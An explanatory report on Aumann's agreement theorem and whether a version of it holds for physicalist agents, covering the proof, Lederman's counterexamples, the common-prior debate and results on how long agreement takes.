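# Do agreement theorems make physicalist agents with the same priors and utilities converge on the same beliefs?

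## The question and the terms it uses

Agreement theorems are mathematical results about when rational agents can keep disagreeing. The best known is Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem about Bayesian agents, who assign probabilities to their beliefs and revise them by the rules of probability. As Aaronson states it in *The Complexity of Agreement*, if such agents are honest, have common priors and have common knowledge of one another's opinions on a topic, then those opinions must be equal.

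This report asks whether two reasoners who start out alike, want the same things and live in one universe must end up with the same beliefs. The theorem Aumann proved fifty years ago doesn't answer this, because its conditions are stricter than starting out alike and its conclusion is narrower than having the same beliefs. For physicalist agents, which describe the universe without giving their own viewpoint a special place in it, there is so far only a conjecture by Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). She is unsure whether the conjecture also requires the agents to share a utility function, and nobody appears to have published a proof.

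### Priors, posteriors and partitions

One roll of a die fixes most of the vocabulary. A *state* is one complete way things could be, as far as the problem goes: the die shows 4. An *event* is a set of states, so "the number is even" is the set {2, 4, 6}. A *prior* is an agent's probabilities before its evidence, here 1/6 for each face. *Conditioning* means striking out the states that the evidence excludes and scaling up the rest until they sum to one, or in symbols

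$$P(E \mid F) = \frac{P(E \cap F)}{P(F)}.$$

If Ann learns that the number is above 3, she assigns probability 1/3 to each of 4, 5 and 6. Her *posterior* for "even", meaning her probability after seeing the evidence, is 2/3.

An agent's *information partition* divides the states into cells, and the agent cannot tell apart states in the same cell. Ann's sensor reports only "low" or "high", so her cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Ben's sensor reports which pair the state is in, so his cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. When the die shows 4, Ann's posterior for "even" is 2/3 and Ben's is 1/2. Neither has made a mistake, and both got their posteriors by conditioning a *common prior*, a single probability measure on one set of states. So a common prior alone doesn't rule out disagreement.

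A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Suppose Ann and Ben both assign 1 to winning a bet on "even", 0 to losing it, and 0.6 to not betting. Ann gives "even" a probability of 2/3, so her expected utility from betting is 2/3 and she takes the bet. Ben gives it 1/2, so he declines, even though he has the same utilities. Much of the work on physicalist agents instead uses a *loss function*, which is a utility function with the sign flipped. Aumann's theorem concerns only probabilities, not utilities.

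A *hypothesis* is an account of how some data come about that is definite enough to give the data probabilities, such as "the die is loaded and lands on 6 half the time". An agent with many hypotheses needs a prior over them. A popular choice is a *simplicity prior*, which gives each hypothesis a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A 10-bit hypothesis gets 1/1024, and a 13-bit one gets an eighth of that. The hypotheses are computer programs in the Solomonoff prior, which is the subject of Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). A program's length depends on the programming language, so two agents with simplicity priors have the same prior only if they measure length in the same language.

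### A robot with a camera

Suppose a robot learns about the world through a camera. If it is a *Cartesian agent*, it models the world as an environment outside itself, linked to it only by observations and actions, so each of its hypotheses has to predict pixel values. The laws of physics describe fields and particles, so the robot has to add a *bridge rule*, which specifies where in the physical world its camera sits and how the state of the fields there turns into pixel values. In an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy pointed out that this is a serious problem for an agent that prefers simple hypotheses. The equations may be simple, but the translation from quantum fields to what a camera shows is enormously complex, and all of that complexity counts against the hypothesis.

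Her best example of the problem is a towel thrown over the robot's camera, which turns every pixel black. "All pixels black" is a very short description in the robot's own terms. The robot therefore needs few extra bits to state the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels go black, after which the fine-structure constant (the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism) takes a new value. If the extra clause adds ten bits, for example, the altered hypothesis gets about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics. A physicist would give it almost no weight, because to her the camera is one complicated lump of matter among many, and a law of nature that singled it out would have to describe the whole lump.

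A *physicalist agent* has hypotheses that describe the universe and the computations it runs, but not where the agent is. The agent knows its own source code, a program that takes in the history of its observations and actions and returns the next action. To work out what a hypothesis predicts it will observe, the agent checks whether the universe described runs that program, and on which inputs. In Kosoy's example, the program must raise either the left or the right hand when given a red room as input. If the hypothesis implies that the physical world would look different depending on which hand the program picks, then that universe runs the program on that input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. Otherwise, the agent cannot count on seeing one.

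Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, made this test exact with an operation called the bridge transform. Their theory belongs to infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory in which an agent may hold a set of probability distributions and judges each policy by its worst case in the set. Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes the physicalist version as a formal computationalism, in which a thing exists if and only if some part of the universe carries out a particular computation.

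Suppose an engineer installs the same Cartesian software, including the simplicity prior, in two robots. Aumann's theorem requires a common prior, meaning one probability measure on one set of states. The robots run the same code, but each robot's probabilities are about what its own camera will show. Kosoy told Filan that each Cartesian agent defines its prior from its own point of view, so in a sense the agents do not have the same prior, and agreement can fail.

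Two physicalist robots could share a prior over universes. Their different positions in the room would then count as different evidence, much as Ann's and Ben's sensors do, and Aumann's set-up allows for different evidence. Caie (2016) gives this reasoning some support. He derives a version of Aumann's theorem for agents whose beliefs concern "uncentered" propositions, which are about what the world is like rather than who or where one is, and he argues that the analogous result fails when beliefs go beyond them. This intuition behind the conjecture seems good, but it is far from a proof, because a physicalist hypothesis in Kosoy and Appel's theory is generally not a single probability distribution, and each robot still needs its own source code to work out what it should expect to see.

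### What "the same beliefs" could mean

"Converge on the same beliefs" covers at least four different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Aumann's own claim is that two posteriors for one event are equal once they are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. The claim does not describe a process for reaching agreement. The die example does not meet the common knowledge condition. Ben's posterior of 1/2 is common knowledge, because he would say 1/2 whatever his sensor showed, but Ann's 2/3 is not, because Ben knows only that the die shows 3 or 4 and can't rule out that her posterior is 1/3. Their disagreement is therefore consistent with the theorem.

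Agreement through conversation works differently. Suppose Ann says "two thirds". Ben now knows that the number is above 3, and he already knew that it was 3 or 4, so it must be 4 and he announces a probability of 1. Ann can work out that Ben would have stayed at 1/2 if the die had shown 5 or 6, so she moves to 1 as well. Both have learned the state of the die, although neither said what the sensors showed. This example is simple, but Aaronson concluded that such a conversation can always be reasonably short and that the agents can do the computations efficiently.

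*Merging of opinions* happens when two agents watch the same data and their predictions draw together. It requires neither conversation nor a common prior. For example, suppose two people are betting on a coin of unknown bias. One starts as if she had already seen one head and one tail, so her probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5. The other starts as if he had seen eight heads and two tails, so his is 0.8. They then watch a thousand tosses together, of which 600 land heads. Her forecast is now 601/1002 and his is 608/1010, or about 0.600 and 0.602. Their forecasts draw together because neither person had ruled out the coin's actual bias. If one of them had been certain from the start that the coin was fair, that person's forecast would have stayed at 0.5 however many tosses they watched.

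The strongest claim is that both agents come to hold the same hypothesis about the world. None of the weaker kinds of agreement guarantees this. Two people can both put the chance of rain tomorrow at one half, know this about each other, and have quite different theories of the weather. Agents whose predictions have merged can also hold different hypotheses, because two hypotheses can predict the same data and still differ over what exists. The standard example is a universe and a perfect simulation of it run inside another universe.

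One could try to derive the strong claim from Aumann's theorem by applying it to the event "hypothesis H is true". This is legitimate, but only under demanding conditions: H must be an event in a state space that both agents use, they must have a common prior over that space, and their posteriors for H must be common knowledge. Even if all of this held for every hypothesis, the agents would share a distribution over hypotheses, which could be spread thinly over many of them.

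Kosoy has not specified which kind of agreement she has in mind, but her intended use for it suggests something close to the strongest kind. She described to Filan a case where an AI sees the same evidence as its user from a different vantage point and concludes that it lives in a simulation, while the user has no reason to conclude this. The simulators could keep their forecasts accurate until a false one would benefit them. Until then, the AI and the user might agree about every observation they share, so a theorem about merging predictions would not rule out their disagreement about the simulation.

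### Where the question comes from

In an article posted at the end of November 2021, Kosoy and Appel proposed deriving "some kind of agreement theorems for physicalist agents". They listed this among the directions for future work where they did not yet see how to proceed. The proposal grew out of a worry about objectivity. A physicalist agent uses its own hypothesis to determine which computations the universe runs, so it is unclear whether there is a fact of the matter about which ones run or only a fact about what the agent believes. Kosoy and Appel's partial answer was that the agent is itself part of the physical universe, so once it has learned a hypothesis, the physical state of the universe reflects that hypothesis. They added that a second agent who knows the first to be a rational physicalist should accept this. Kosoy and Appel thought an agreement theorem might formalize this suggestion.

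Kosoy returned to the idea in the comments under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, in a discussion whose links to the article date from 10 and 11 January 2022. She suspected that some agreement theorem holds for different agents within the same universe, but said she had no proof "or even a theorem statement". She also wrote that two physicalists with identical utility functions should agree, adding "(I think)". In the interview of 5 April 2022, she conjectured an Aumann-type theorem for different agents in the same universe, reasoning that physicalists no longer privilege their own points of view. She did not mention utility functions there.

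Only one of these statements includes the condition about utilities. It may have been a passing caution, but the way the theory works gives a reason to take it seriously. An ordinary Bayesian's beliefs don't depend on its preferences, so one can compare two agents' beliefs without knowing what either wants. In the discussion under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy explained that infra-Bayesian physicalism has no subjective expectations as such, only an equation for evaluating policies, which takes the loss function as an input. If an agent's beliefs show only in how it ranks policies, then the beliefs of two agents with different loss functions may not be directly comparable.

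## Aumann's theorem and what its proof assumes

Aumann's theorem involves only one probability measure and two partitions, with no policies or loss function. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, stated it for two people: if they have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. He published it "with some diffidence", because he thought it mathematically trivial given the right framework. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, recalled that when they came across the paper in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe it.

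Both reactions are reasonable, because the proof is a few lines of addition but common knowledge is a far more demanding condition than it sounds.

### Common knowledge and the meet

The levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" never end, so nobody can check them one by one. Aumann instead used a construction on the partitions. It starts with the cell Ann is in and adds every cell of Ben's that overlaps it, since Ann can't rule out that Ben is in any of those. It then adds every cell of Ann's that overlaps the enlarged set, and continues this way until there is nothing left to add. The result is a cell of the *meet* of the two partitions, which is the finest partition that both of them refine. An event is common knowledge at a state if it contains the whole meet cell around that state.

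Each round of the construction corresponds to one more "knows that". Ann knows an event if it contains her cell. She knows that Ben knows it if it contains every cell of Ben's that overlaps hers, and so on.

When the die in the example shows 4, Ann's cell is {4, 5, 6}. Ben's cells {3, 4} and {5, 6} overlap it and add 3. Ann's other cell, {1, 2, 3}, contains 3, so it is added too, and the meet's only cell contains all six faces. Ben's posterior for "even" is common knowledge because it is the same on all six faces, but Ann's differs between her two cells, so it is not common knowledge.

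Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree, as Aumann showed with a four-state example. The states, numbered 1 to 4, are equally likely. Ann's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, Ben's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}, the event is {1, 4}, and the true state is 1. Ann's posterior is 1/2 in every state, so Ben knows it. Ben's posterior is 1/3, and Ann knows this because both states in her cell are in Ben's cell {1, 2, 3}. But Ben doesn't know that Ann knows his posterior, because he can't rule out state 3, where she couldn't tell whether it was 1/3 or 1.

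### The proof

Let $p$ be the common prior, $A$ the event and $M$ the meet cell that contains the true state. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for $A$ is $q_1$ and that Ben's is $q_2$.

The construction only ever adds whole cells, so $M$ is made up of whole cells of Ann's partition, $C_1, \dots, C_k$, and no two of these overlap. Common knowledge means that Ann's posterior is $q_1$ at every state in $M$, and therefore in every one of these cells:

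$$\frac{p(A \cap C_j)}{p(C_j)} = q_1, \quad \text{so} \quad p(A \cap C_j) = q_1\, p(C_j).$$

Adding up over all the cells gives

$$p(A \cap M) = q_1\, p(M), \quad \text{so} \quad q_1 = p(A \mid M).$$

$M$ is also made up of whole cells of Ben's partition, so the same sum over his cells gives $q_2 = p(A \mid M)$. The two posteriors are therefore equal.

The essay *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* explains the addition step in words. If Ann knew only that the true state was in $M$, and also knew that any further information would leave her at $q_1$, she would have to be at $q_1$ already.

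The division by $p(C_j)$ is defined only if every cell has positive probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* ensures this by assuming finitely many states, each with a positive prior.

The algebra also shows where the proof needs the common prior. If Ann and Ben had different priors $p_1$ and $p_2$, the same sums would give $q_1 = p_1(A \mid M)$ and $q_2 = p_2(A \mid M)$. Their commonly known posteriors would then differ by exactly as much as their prior probabilities of $A$ given $M$.

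The proof also assumes that "the cell Ann is in" is well defined at every state. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* treats states as possible histories of the world and avoids puzzles about observers by stipulating that every history contains the same number of observers, each with a unique serial number. A physicalist robot can't stipulate this, because it has to work out whether it exists in a given universe.

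### Nine states and four announcements

In a standard example from Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), the posteriors are not yet common knowledge. There are nine equally likely states. Ann's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Ben's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The event is {3, 4} and the true state is 1.

Ann gives the event probability 1/3, because it contains one of the three states she considers possible. Ben gives it 1/2, because it contains two of his four. Each can work out the other's probability, as in Aumann's four-state case, but the probabilities are not common knowledge, because they vary within the relevant cell of the meet. Overlapping cells connect all the states from 1 to 9, so the meet has only one cell, and in that cell Ann's posterior is either 1/3 or 0 and Ben's is either 1/2 or 0.

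Now they take turns announcing their posteriors. Under Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's rule, the listener learns from each announcement by keeping only the states in her own cell where the speaker would have announced that posterior.

| Announcement | States still open to both | Ann's cells | Ben's cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 123, 456, 789 | 1234, 5678, 9 |
| Ann: 1/3 | 1 to 6 | 123, 456 | 1234, 56 |
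| Ben: 1/2 | 1 to 4 | 123, 4 | 1234 |
| Ann: 1/3 | 1 to 3 | 123 | 123 |
| Ben: 1/3 | 1 to 3 | 123 | 123 |

Ann's first announcement rules out 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0. Ben learns nothing new about the true state, since he had already ruled those states out. Ben's announcement of 1/2 rules out 5 and 6, which Ann had already ruled out too. But if the state had been 4, Ann would now know it and would announce 1. When she announces 1/3 again, Ben can rule out 4, and his probability changes to 1/3.

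Ann never changes her number, but Ben changes his when she repeats hers. He does so because he can work out from the repetition what she must have seen, not because he is splitting the difference or deferring to her. The first two announcements didn't change anyone's posterior, but they were needed because they changed what each person knew about the other's knowledge.

In 1982, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that an exchange like this always ends in agreement if there are finitely many states, though how many messages it takes is a separate question.

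### Equal posteriors without shared beliefs

In the nine-state example, after talking, Ann and Ben know that the state is 1, 2 or 3, which is what they would have known if they had pooled their evidence. In general, people don't always learn as much by talking as they would by pooling their evidence.

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. Ann sees only the first, Ben sees only the second, and each considers the probability that the coins match. Whether Ann sees heads or tails, her probability is 1/2, because Ben's coin is equally likely to be either. The same goes for Ben. Their posteriors are therefore common knowledge before either speaks, and they are equal, as the theorem requires. Announcing these posteriors would give neither of them new information, but if they told each other what they had seen, both would know whether the coins matched.

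Zhang, Liu and Seidenfeld (2017), in *Agreeing to Disagree and Dilation*, illustrate agreement with four equally likely states that have this structure. Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, use a similar example of two firms, each of which knows only whether it is itself making a profit. They point out that if it is common knowledge that both posteriors for an event equal some number strictly between 0 and 1, then it is also common knowledge that neither agent can tell whether the event occurred. An agent who might have found out would sometimes announce 0 or 1. So when two agents agree in the way Aumann described, either both are certain whether the event occurred or neither can tell, and they can remain unable to tell even when their combined information would settle the question.

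A dice example in a LessWrong review of the 1982 paper, *We Can't Disagree Forever*, suggests that such cases are rare in one sense. Two players each roll a fair die in private and give probability 1/6 to having rolled the same number. If the dice are instead slightly unfair, so that a six has a 17.0% chance and the other faces each have a different, slightly smaller chance, then a player who rolls a six announces 17.0% and reveals the roll. This is little help in practice, though, because it requires announcements precise enough to distinguish 16.8% from 17.0%.

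A listener also learns little from the number alone about how much evidence the speaker has. Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely beforehand. Someone who has seen one toss land heads gives heads on the next toss a probability of 2/3, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. If the listener doesn't know how many tosses the speaker saw, the two may need more than one exchange to reach the same probability.

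Two people's posteriors can also be equal by coincidence, without being common knowledge, and then change when they share them. In another example from *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip, chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both give 90% to the coin being biased towards heads. When Abigail says "90%", Benjamin learns that she saw heads too. If she saw the same flip, this is no new evidence, but she may have seen the other one. Allowing for both possibilities takes him to about 94%.

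Requiring common knowledge of the posteriors for every event, rather than just one, would make Ann and Ben share all their beliefs, but only because the requirement is so strong. One of the events is Ann's own cell, which she gives probability 1. If that posterior is common knowledge, it must equal 1 throughout the meet cell. It is 0 at any state outside her own cell, so her cell must be the entire meet cell. The same argument applies to Ben. They therefore have the same information, and with a common prior they would agree even without Aumann's theorem.

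### Four assumptions that Aumann left unstated

Aumann himself pointed out one hidden assumption, that the partitions are common knowledge. He argued that this doesn't make the theorem less general, because a full description of a state includes how each person gets information in it. Zhang and colleagues explicitly add to the theorem's statement that the agents have common knowledge of the prior, the partitions and the updating rule.

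Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* examines four such assumptions. Each of its examples has a designated actual state. In the examples below, both agents share a prior at that state, update by conditioning, and hold only true beliefs, but these facts are not all common knowledge between them. In each case the agents end up with different posteriors, and those posteriors are common knowledge.

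Sharing a prior in the actual state is not enough for Aumann's theorem. Suppose two agents, Evens and Odds, consider six states and the event {2, 4, 6}. Evens has a uniform prior in every state and learns which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6} contains the actual state, so Evens always gives the event probability 1/2. Odds learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. In {1, 2, 3}, Odds also has the uniform prior and gives the event 1/3. In {4, 5, 6}, Odds has a different prior, with weight 4/9 on state 5 and 1/9 on each of the others, which also gives 1/3. If the actual state is 1, the agents share a prior, yet their different posteriors of 1/2 and 1/3 are common knowledge. The sum in Aumann's proof fails because Odds's posteriors in the two sets come from different priors. If Odds had the uniform prior in every state, Odds would give the event 2/3 in {4, 5, 6}, and Odds's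 posterior would not be common knowledge.

Common knowledge that the agents have the same prior doesn't guarantee agreement unless they also have common knowledge of which prior it is. Lederman built a seven-state example of such a disagreement, in which the commonly known posteriors are 2/3 and 1/2.

Aumann's proof also assumes it is common knowledge that both agents update by conditioning. Arnheim and Diotima have a uniform prior over six states, which is common knowledge. Arnheim learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, and gives the event {1, 6} probability 1/3 in either case. Diotima learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. In the smaller cell she conditions correctly and gets 1/2. In the larger cell she should get 1/4, but she would put too much weight on state 6 and get 1/2 again. Their posteriors are therefore common knowledge, yet they differ. If the actual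 state is 1, Diotima makes no mistake, but Arnheim can't rule out that she is in the larger cell, where she would. Lederman concedes that this example shows less than the others, because on the theories he considers, if it were common knowledge that both agents are rational, it would also be common knowledge that both condition.

**Aumann's proof assumes that whoever knows something knows that she knows it.** In Lederman's example, Clarisse sees a rectangle from a distance and can't detect differences below 0.6 centimetres. If she is shown a 10 by 10 rectangle, she can't exclude 10.5 by 10.5. If she is shown the 10.5 by 10.5 one, she can't exclude 10 by 10 or some larger sizes. So the sets of possibilities she can't exclude overlap without coinciding, and she can know something without knowing that she knows it. There are eight equally likely outcomes, and the event in question is that the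 experimenters chose one of the extreme sizes. Clarisse gives this event probability 1/2 whatever she sees, while Walter, who sees nothing, gives it 5/8. Aumann's proof adds up cells that do not overlap, so with Clarisse's sets it would count some states more than once.

In two of the eight outcomes, a large card narrows the possible sizes to two, and Clarisse then knows what she knows. The disagreement remains even in those outcomes, because Walter can't tell that one of them has occurred. However, the theorem can still hold with some departures from partitions. Lederman proves a version for finitely many states in which agents need not know what they don't know.

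The proof assumes that **both agents update only on truths**. Suppose there are two states, α and β, and the first agent is certain of β in both, while the second always considers both possible. If β is the actual state, neither believes anything false. But the second agent allows that the first might be wrong, so their different probabilities for α are common knowledge. In α, the first agent would be mistaken, because it doesn't consider α possible. Its cells therefore don't cover all of $M$, and the sum in the proof leaves out α.

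Lederman has in mind scientists who have argued for decades and jurors at the end of a long trial, who seem to know one another's opinions and to be as rational as people get. His examples show that having a common prior is logically compatible with openly disagreeing. It is less clear how much real disagreement they explain, because several of them need careful tuning. For example, Odds's alternative prior has to yield exactly 1/3 again. With slightly different weights, the posterior would vary from cell to cell, and announcing it would be informative. Lederman admits that the finite examples about priors and updating feel artificial, although he thinks cases where someone is unsure over a whole interval of probabilities are more natural.

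The example about truth works with any prior that gives both states some weight, and it describes an ordinary situation in which one person thinks another might be wrong. It seems to be the most serious of the four for anyone who wants to apply the theorem in practice.

Even if installing the same software gave the two robots the same prior, it would not give them common knowledge of what that prior is. For that, each would need to know the other's code, know that the other knew its code, and so on. Whether the robots met the requirement about truth would depend on what they counted as evidence. If a towel covered a robot's camera while the lights were on, the robot would be right to conclude that its pixels were black, but wrong to become certain that the lights were off.

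### The dispute over common priors

The most contested assumption is the one Aumann stated, that the agents share a common prior. He was building on the economist John Harsanyi's work on games with incomplete information. Harsanyi argued in the 1960s that two people can rationally assign different probabilities only if they have had different information, a view economists call the Harsanyi doctrine. Aumann defended the assumption in later work, and Lederman connects it to what philosophers call the Uniqueness Thesis, that a given body of evidence permits only one fully rational attitude to a proposition.

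In a passage reproduced by Econlib, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson say informally that two Bayesians have common priors if they would believe the same thing given the same information. Aumann's proof requires something slightly different, a single measure for both agents. Two Cartesian robots with identical software pass Cowen and Hanson's test, since they would make the same predictions if given the same pixels. They can still lack a single measure, because each robot's predictions are about its own camera.

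Critics have used the theorem to argue against common priors. They argue that common priors would make public disagreement impossible, yet apparently rational people disagree publicly all the time. The economist Stephen Morris, whom Lederman quotes, described this in 1995 as perhaps the most compelling argument against the assumption. Aumann had already written in 1976 that his result might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view. He thought the evidence inconclusive, because people who respect each other's judgement may still suspect each other of systematic biases like those the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman had documented. Lederman goes further, giving examples in which people with a common prior disagree publicly even though none of them is actually biased. These replies seem to defeat the argument as a refutation of common priors, but they don't show that people's priors are the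 same.

The economist Faruk Gul raised a different objection in 1998. In Leonard Savage's theory, the usual foundation for subjective probability, an agent's probabilities represent that agent's own preferences, and nothing in the theory makes two agents' probabilities match. Gul also argued that in many models the agents never held the prior. Ann has her current beliefs, including beliefs about Ben's beliefs, and a theorist uses the state space and the prior to describe them. If the prior is a device for describing beliefs, it is hard to see why we should expect Ann's and Ben's priors to be the same.

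Aumann's side can answer the worry about meaning by expressing the common prior assumption entirely in terms of current beliefs. Lederman cites Yossi Feinberg's result that, under certain conditions, a group's present beliefs are consistent with a common prior exactly when they agree in expectation on a certain class of random variables. Roughly, this means that no outsider could make a sure profit by betting with all of them. The assumption therefore has testable content even if there was never a prior stage. But this doesn't answer Gul's other point, because agents who each satisfy Savage's axioms can still fail the test as a group.

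Hanson took another approach in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006). He treated a prior as a fact about the world, with causes such as genes and upbringing, about which an agent can have beliefs. He gave each agent a *pre-prior*, a probability measure that covers which priors the agents end up with as well as ordinary events. His consistency condition is that an agent's prior should equal what its pre-prior gives, conditional on that assignment of priors:

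$$p_i(E) = \tilde{p}_i(E \mid \text{the agents have priors } p_1, \dots, p_n).$$

Hanson's condition must hold for every assignment of priors that could have occurred. Suppose a gene makes people optimistic. Ann has the gene and gives a project a 0.7 chance of success, while her brother lacks it and gives the project 0.4. Ann accepts that her brother could just as easily have got the gene instead, and that who got it has nothing to do with the project. Her pre-prior must then give success the same probability whoever got the gene. But Hanson's condition requires that probability to be 0.7 if she got it and 0.4 if her brother did, so she has to give up either her 0.7 or her view that who got the gene is irrelevant. Two people who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must therefore have the same prior.

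Someone who defends different priors can accept Hanson's condition and dispute the origins of the priors, for example by claiming that their own education was a better guide to the subject than the other person's. The argument is then about the causes of belief, for which there is at least some evidence. Alternatively, they can reject the condition. A prior is supposed to be where an agent starts, and if an agent needs a pre-prior to justify it, someone can ask where the pre-prior came from. Hanson can reply that people do have beliefs about why they think as they do, and that it is odd for a Bayesian to ignore those beliefs. But his condition doesn't determine how an agent that violates it should change. Ann could satisfy it by changing either her prior or her beliefs about the lottery.

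The argument applies to two robots whose simplicity priors differ only because an engineer gave them different programming languages. If a robot accepts that the choice of language had nothing to do with the laws of physics, it is in Ann's position. Hanson's result would then count against keeping different priors, although it doesn't determine which language the robots should use.

### Where utilities could enter

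Aumann's theorem does not depend on utilities. If two generals on opposite sides of a war meet its conditions, they must assign the same probability to rain tomorrow, even if one wants rain and the other dreads it. They may still act differently. Cave and Bacharach proved results about agreement on actions in the 1980s, but these require a further principle about how decisions depend on information.

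The generals' aims can still affect whether they meet the theorem's conditions. In Aumann's example, posteriors become common knowledge when two people tell each other their posteriors "and trust each other". A general who would gain from misleading the other side about the weather can't expect to be believed, so announcing his posterior isn't enough to make it common knowledge. A shared utility function would remove that motive for lying, but the announcements could also be made reliable in other ways, such as by letting each general inspect the other's instruments and calculations.

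## Agreement reached over time, by talking or by seeing the same evidence

The nine-state conversation ended in agreement. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that every such exchange reaches agreement after finitely many rounds if the two people have a common prior and finite information partitions.

The proof uses the fact that a finite partition can split only finitely many times. Each announcement either splits a cell of the listener's partition or leaves the partition unchanged, so eventually both people speak without splitting any cell, including the cells that don't contain the true state. Each announcement could then be predicted from what was already public, so the posteriors are common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal.

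If the partitions are infinite, the conversation may never end. The online appendices to *Learning under Diverse World Views* (Mailath and Samuelson 2019) describe two people who each see an endless string of random bits. They tell each other their probabilities for an event that occurs if at least one equation on an endless list holds between their bits. Each announcement reveals one new bit, which bears only on the next equations in the list. If none of the equations holds, they keep revising their probabilities forever, although the probabilities approach the same limit.

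### How long the conversation takes

A finite conversation could still be impractically long. Aaronson first conjectured that this was why honest, rational people fail to agree, but he ended up proving nearly the opposite.

Suppose Ann and Ben want to estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, and will settle for estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, as measured by their common prior. Aaronson showed that on the order of 1/(δε²) messages are enough, however much Ann and Ben know. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is on the order of 2,000 messages. But if each held *n* bits and they had to approximate a random function of all those bits to within 1/10, they would need to exchange on the order of *n* bits. Agreement takes less communication because their estimates only have to be close to each other, and both can be wrong.

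Once Ann has announced her estimate, she expects Ben's next estimate to equal hers on average. The bound depends on this fact, which Aaronson credits to Hanson. In Aaronson's example, one person gives useful quantum computers by 2050 a 5% chance and another gives them 90%. After the second person states her estimate, she should expect the first person's next estimate to be 90% on average. He might move to 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she shouldn't expect him to move only to 10% or 15% out of politeness.

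If $x_t$ is the estimate in the $t$-th announcement, this fact gives

$$E[x_{t+1} \mid x_t] = x_t, \quad \text{so} \quad E[x_{t+1}^2] - E[x_t^2] = E[(x_{t+1} - x_t)^2].$$

Whenever the reply differs from the previous announcement by more than ε with probability at least δ, the right-hand side is at least δε², so the average squared estimate rises by at least that much. The average can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. In the nine-state conversation, the average goes from 2/27 to 3/27 to 4/27, and stops rising once the two people are sure to agree.

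Aaronson proved a bound of the same order for messages of only two bits. He also found cases where announcing one's current estimate takes almost 1/ε² messages and a different protocol needs fewer. For *N* people passing messages around a network, on the order of *Nd*²/(δε²) messages are enough, where *d* is the most links a message may need to cross to get from one person to another.

Aaronson's result about computation doesn't give a practical procedure, as he admits. If a state consists of 10,000 bits, nobody can store a prior over all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, let alone update it. Aaronson therefore assumes that each agent can calculate the quantity for a given state and draw random states from any cell of either agent's initial partition. Sampling gives only approximate estimates, so the agents add random noise to their messages to handle estimates that lie on the boundary between two messages.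 Someone with unlimited computing power who saw the transcript and everything the agents knew would then find them almost indistinguishable from perfect Bayesians. The number of sampling steps doesn't depend on *n*, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is eight billion when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

Aaronson also leaves a puzzle about self-reference unresolved. A full state of the world includes the contents of both agents' brains. If each brain stores *n* bits, an agent seems to need more than *n* bits to reason about all the possible states. He replies that only a small part of each brain is likely to matter to any one conversation. This seems reasonable for a conversation about quantum computers, but less so for physicalist agents, whose hypotheses describe a whole universe that includes the agent.

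### Talking without a common prior

Aaronson's agents still need a common prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) instead requires agents to have a good track record. In its example, each day a doctor and a predictive model take turns predicting a new patient's outcome as a number between 0 and 1. When their predictions are within ε of each other, the conversation ends and both are told the outcome.

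Each party must satisfy *conversation calibration*. If the doctor says 0.4 and the model then says 0.7 in a given round, the outcomes over all days when this happens must average 0.7. The outcomes must likewise average the model's number for every other pair of numbers and in every round, and the doctor must meet the matching condition. This is much weaker than Bayesian rationality, because a party's predictions have to be unbiased only given the last two numbers, not the whole conversation. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for turning any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition.

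If both parties are calibrated, then over enough days they agree within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. For outcomes described by *d* numbers, the bound is *d*/(ε²δ). If the parties name only the action they think best, the bound is 1/(εδ), regardless of *d*. In that case, both judge actions by the doctor's utility function, and they agree when each considers the other's suggestion within ε of the best. Bayesians with a shared and correct prior are calibrated, so Aaronson's bound is a special case.

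Here the outcomes lead the two parties to agree, much as the common prior did in Aaronson's result. This works for medical predictions but not for deciding whether one lives in a simulation, because the parties can't make that prediction day after day and learn the answer each time.

A different approach allows each agent its own prior over a finite set of *D* states, with the information partitions common knowledge. For two agents, Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, gives a bound of order *D* + 1/(ε²δ²) messages. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends it to *N* agents and *M* questions, with a bound of order

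$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

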